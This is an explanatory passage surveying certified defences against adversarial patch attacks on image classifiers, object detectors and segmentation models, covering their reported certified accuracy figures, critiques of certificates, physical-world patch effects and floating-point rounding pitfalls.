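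ObjectSeeker needs so much computation that DetectorGuard certifies more objects when the defender is limited to less than about 20 times the computation of an undefended detector. Using eight graphics processors made ObjectSeeker 6.6 times faster, and with further optimisations it took 40 milliseconds per VOC image.

For two patches, ObjectSeeker needs only pairs of masks rather than sets of four because it doesn't have to determine which labels are reliable. Xiang and colleagues tested two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image, on 200 VOC images. They reported certified recall of 51.7% for distant patches, 24.6% for nearby ones and 5.1% for patches on the object. They checked only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions, so these figures are estimates and the true values may be lower.

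### DetectorGuard: an alert for a missing object

*DetectorGuard* (2021) uses small receptive fields and gives a weaker guarantee than ObjectSeeker. For a certified object, it either finds part of the object or raises an alert. Unlike ObjectSeeker, it doesn't guarantee that the object's label is correct.

DetectorGuard combines an ordinary detector, which draws the boxes, with a BagNet with a receptive field of 33 pixels, which makes a rough map of where objects seem to be. If the map shows a cluster of evidence that no box covers, DetectorGuard raises an alert. If the BagNet misses an object that the ordinary detector finds, DetectorGuard keeps the box, so an inaccurate BagNet does little harm on clean images. With YOLOv4 as the detector on VOC, average precision fell from 92.9% to 92.4%, and 4.0% of clean images triggered a false alert.

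DetectorGuard's proof sets negative evidence to zero, so the worst an attacker can do is remove all the positive evidence that the patch can reach. If the remaining evidence still forms a cluster over the object for every patch position, DetectorGuard certifies the object. With a 32×32 patch on a 416×416 image, it certified 24.6% of VOC objects against distant patches, 18.6% against nearby ones and 7.5% against patches on the object. On COCO, the figures were 10.1%, 6.5% and 1.9%.

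The BagNet map is the limiting factor, so a better detector would hardly raise certified recall. Replacing YOLOv4 with a simulated detector that made no mistakes on clean images raised certified recall on VOC only to 28.6%, 20.7% and 8.3%. Small objects account for part of the low recall, since more than 15% of VOC objects and 44% of COCO objects are smaller than the patch.

DetectorGuard is fast because the BagNet runs only once per image. With two GPUs in parallel, it took 54.2 milliseconds to process a VOC image, compared with 54.0 for YOLOv4 alone. On a single GPU, the time roughly doubles.

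### A label for every pixel

Semantic segmentation gives each pixel a label, such as "road" or "sky", so a masking defence has to label even the pixels it has covered. In *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) use one network to fill in the covered parts and then an ordinary segmentation network to label the result. If a mask hides the whole patch, neither network receives any of the patch's pixels, so the proof doesn't depend on how well the filling works.

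The recovery method divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and makes five masked versions, each showing every fifth column. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, and each column is visible in only one version, so the patch affects at most two of the five. If a pixel gets the same label in all five versions of the clean image, it keeps that label in at least three after an attack, and the majority label stays the same.

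For detection, the defence masks one column of the image at a time, segments each masked image, and raises an alert at every pixel where a result differs from the segmentation of the whole image. Because at least one mask hides the patch completely, an attacker cannot change a certified pixel's label without triggering an alert at that pixel.

Yatsura and colleagues tested both versions on ADE20K, a dataset of scenes labelled with 150 classes. For patches covering 1% of the image, the detection version certified the correct label for 63.6% of pixels on average. It also raised false alerts on about 20% of correctly labelled pixels. Yatsura and colleagues don't count these as errors, a practice the 2023 survey criticises. If false alerts count as errors, accuracy on clean images is also 63.6%, because the pixels that are certified are the ones with a correct label and no alert.

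Recovery against 0.5% patches certified 46.2% of pixels but made the segmentation much less accurate. Mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted and true regions of each class overlap, fell from 53.1% to 24.9%. Many of the certified pixels were in large areas. The defence certified 13.0% of each class's pixels when averaged over all classes, and 41.3% when averaged over classes that usually cover more than a fifth of the image, such as sky and road.

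### Several labels for one image

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) protects multi-label classifiers, which can assign several labels to one image. It applies an existing defence, usually PatchCleanser, to each label separately. It can reuse the same masked predictions for every label, so the computation doesn't have to grow with the number of labels.

The certificate counts how many answers the attacker might change. Suppose an image contains a dog, a ball and a car, and PatchDEMUX certifies the answers for all labels except "car" and "chair". At worst, the attacker can remove "car" from the output and add "chair", so that PatchDEMUX returns "dog", "ball" and "chair". The certified recall is then two thirds, because two of the three true labels are returned, and the certified precision is also two thirds, because two of the three returned labels are correct.

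This count may be too pessimistic for a single patch. If the car is vulnerable only to patches on the left and the false chair only to patches on the right, one patch cannot cause both errors. PatchDEMUX also offers a tighter certificate that accounts for the positions where each label is vulnerable.

On COCO, PatchDEMUX reached an average precision of 85.3% on clean images, compared with 91.1% for an undefended model, and a certified average precision of 44.9%. On VOC, its clean average precision was 92.6%, compared with 96.1% for an undefended model, and its certified average precision was 56.0%. These averages don't guarantee protection for any particular label, and a patch that makes the model miss only a pedestrian can be as dangerous as one that changes every label.

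### When an attacker can see the certificate

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They point out that images that have already been attacked can get certificates, and they warn that certificates can help attackers. If an image has a certified radius of 0.64, an attacker knows that smaller changes cannot work and can start with larger ones. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

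Publishing a certified radius does not weaken the guarantee inside the certified region. It gives useful information to an attacker without access to the weights, though a white-box attacker could calculate the certificate anyway. The problem seems smaller for the patch defences, whose certificates are usually a yes or no for a fixed patch size.

Cullen and colleagues also claim that the only reliable information certification currently gives a user is the absence of a certificate. This seems too strong if the user can limit the possible attacks. Strip voting and MRCert, for example, can then prove that a patch has not changed the label of a camera image.

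Their practical concern is easier to accept. A company that hears "guaranteed robust" may neglect other protection, and an attacker can then choose an attack outside the threat model, such as model theft. Backdoors, which someone plants in a network during training, are partly covered. Because a certificate applies to the finished network, it covers a backdoor activated by a sticker that fits within the certified patch, but not one that responds to a change in the whole image.

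### Printed patches and moving cameras

The mathematical attacker is stronger than a real one in one respect. The certificates allow any pixel values inside the patch, but a printer can't produce every colour, and lighting changes the ones it does. Xiang and colleagues note that ObjectSeeker's certificates are therefore more cautious than physical attacks require.

Patch size is harder to control. In their survey, Xiang and colleagues warn that a patch may grow in the image as a vehicle approaches it. Halving the distance doubles the patch's width and height. A patch 32 pixels wide covers 2% of a 224×224 image. After the distance halves twice, the patch is 128 pixels wide and covers a third of the image. If the system first crops out the traffic sign and resizes it, the patch covers about the same share of the sign at any distance. But the system then depends on a detector to find the sign,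 and an attacker can target the detector too.

The sticker's angle in the image also matters, because the certificate usually covers an upright square. A 32×32-pixel sticker turned by 45 degrees needs an upright square about 46 pixels wide, which has twice the area. The defender can allow for this by certifying against the larger square. Each camera frame is a new image and needs its own certificate, so a proof for a sign at 40 metres doesn't apply at 39.

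A sticker can change pixels outside its own outline. A bright one may cause the camera's automatic exposure to darken the whole picture, and the usual patch proofs don't cover a patch combined with a change everywhere else. Some other side effects, such as those of JPEG compression, are easier to contain. JPEG works in small blocks, so the defender can enlarge the assumed patch to include every block the sticker touches. With blocks of 8×8 pixels, a patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most five blocks across, so a width of 40 pixels is enough.

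According to the survey, existing proofs cover only part of a car's perception system. Even a perfect image certificate would not cover the car's other sensors or the software that plans its movements. Xiang and colleagues leave open whether certifying the whole system would be easier, because a depth sensor could help when the camera's certificate fails, or harder, because it is more complex.

### Rounding errors

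The proofs treat network calculations as exact, but computers round the results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, and 1 if it does the subtraction first. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size or software changes.

In bound propagation, rounding error can make a slightly negative margin come out slightly positive, so the image gets a certificate it should not have. A verifier can prevent this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and by allowing for rounding in the deployed network.

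PatchCleanser's masking proof requires the network to give the same label whenever it receives the same pixels. If two classes have almost equal scores, adding the same numbers in a different order could change the rounding and therefore the label. The defender can guard against this by fixing the order of the calculations, or by accepting a masked prediction only if the winning class leads by more than the possible rounding error.

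Such errors probably affect few images by accident, because most margins are much larger, but an attacker can search for the exceptions. A safety margin is not enough for larger changes to the software. If a company compresses a network's weights to 8-bit numbers so that it fits on a small device, the result is a different network, and the company has to recalculate the certificates.
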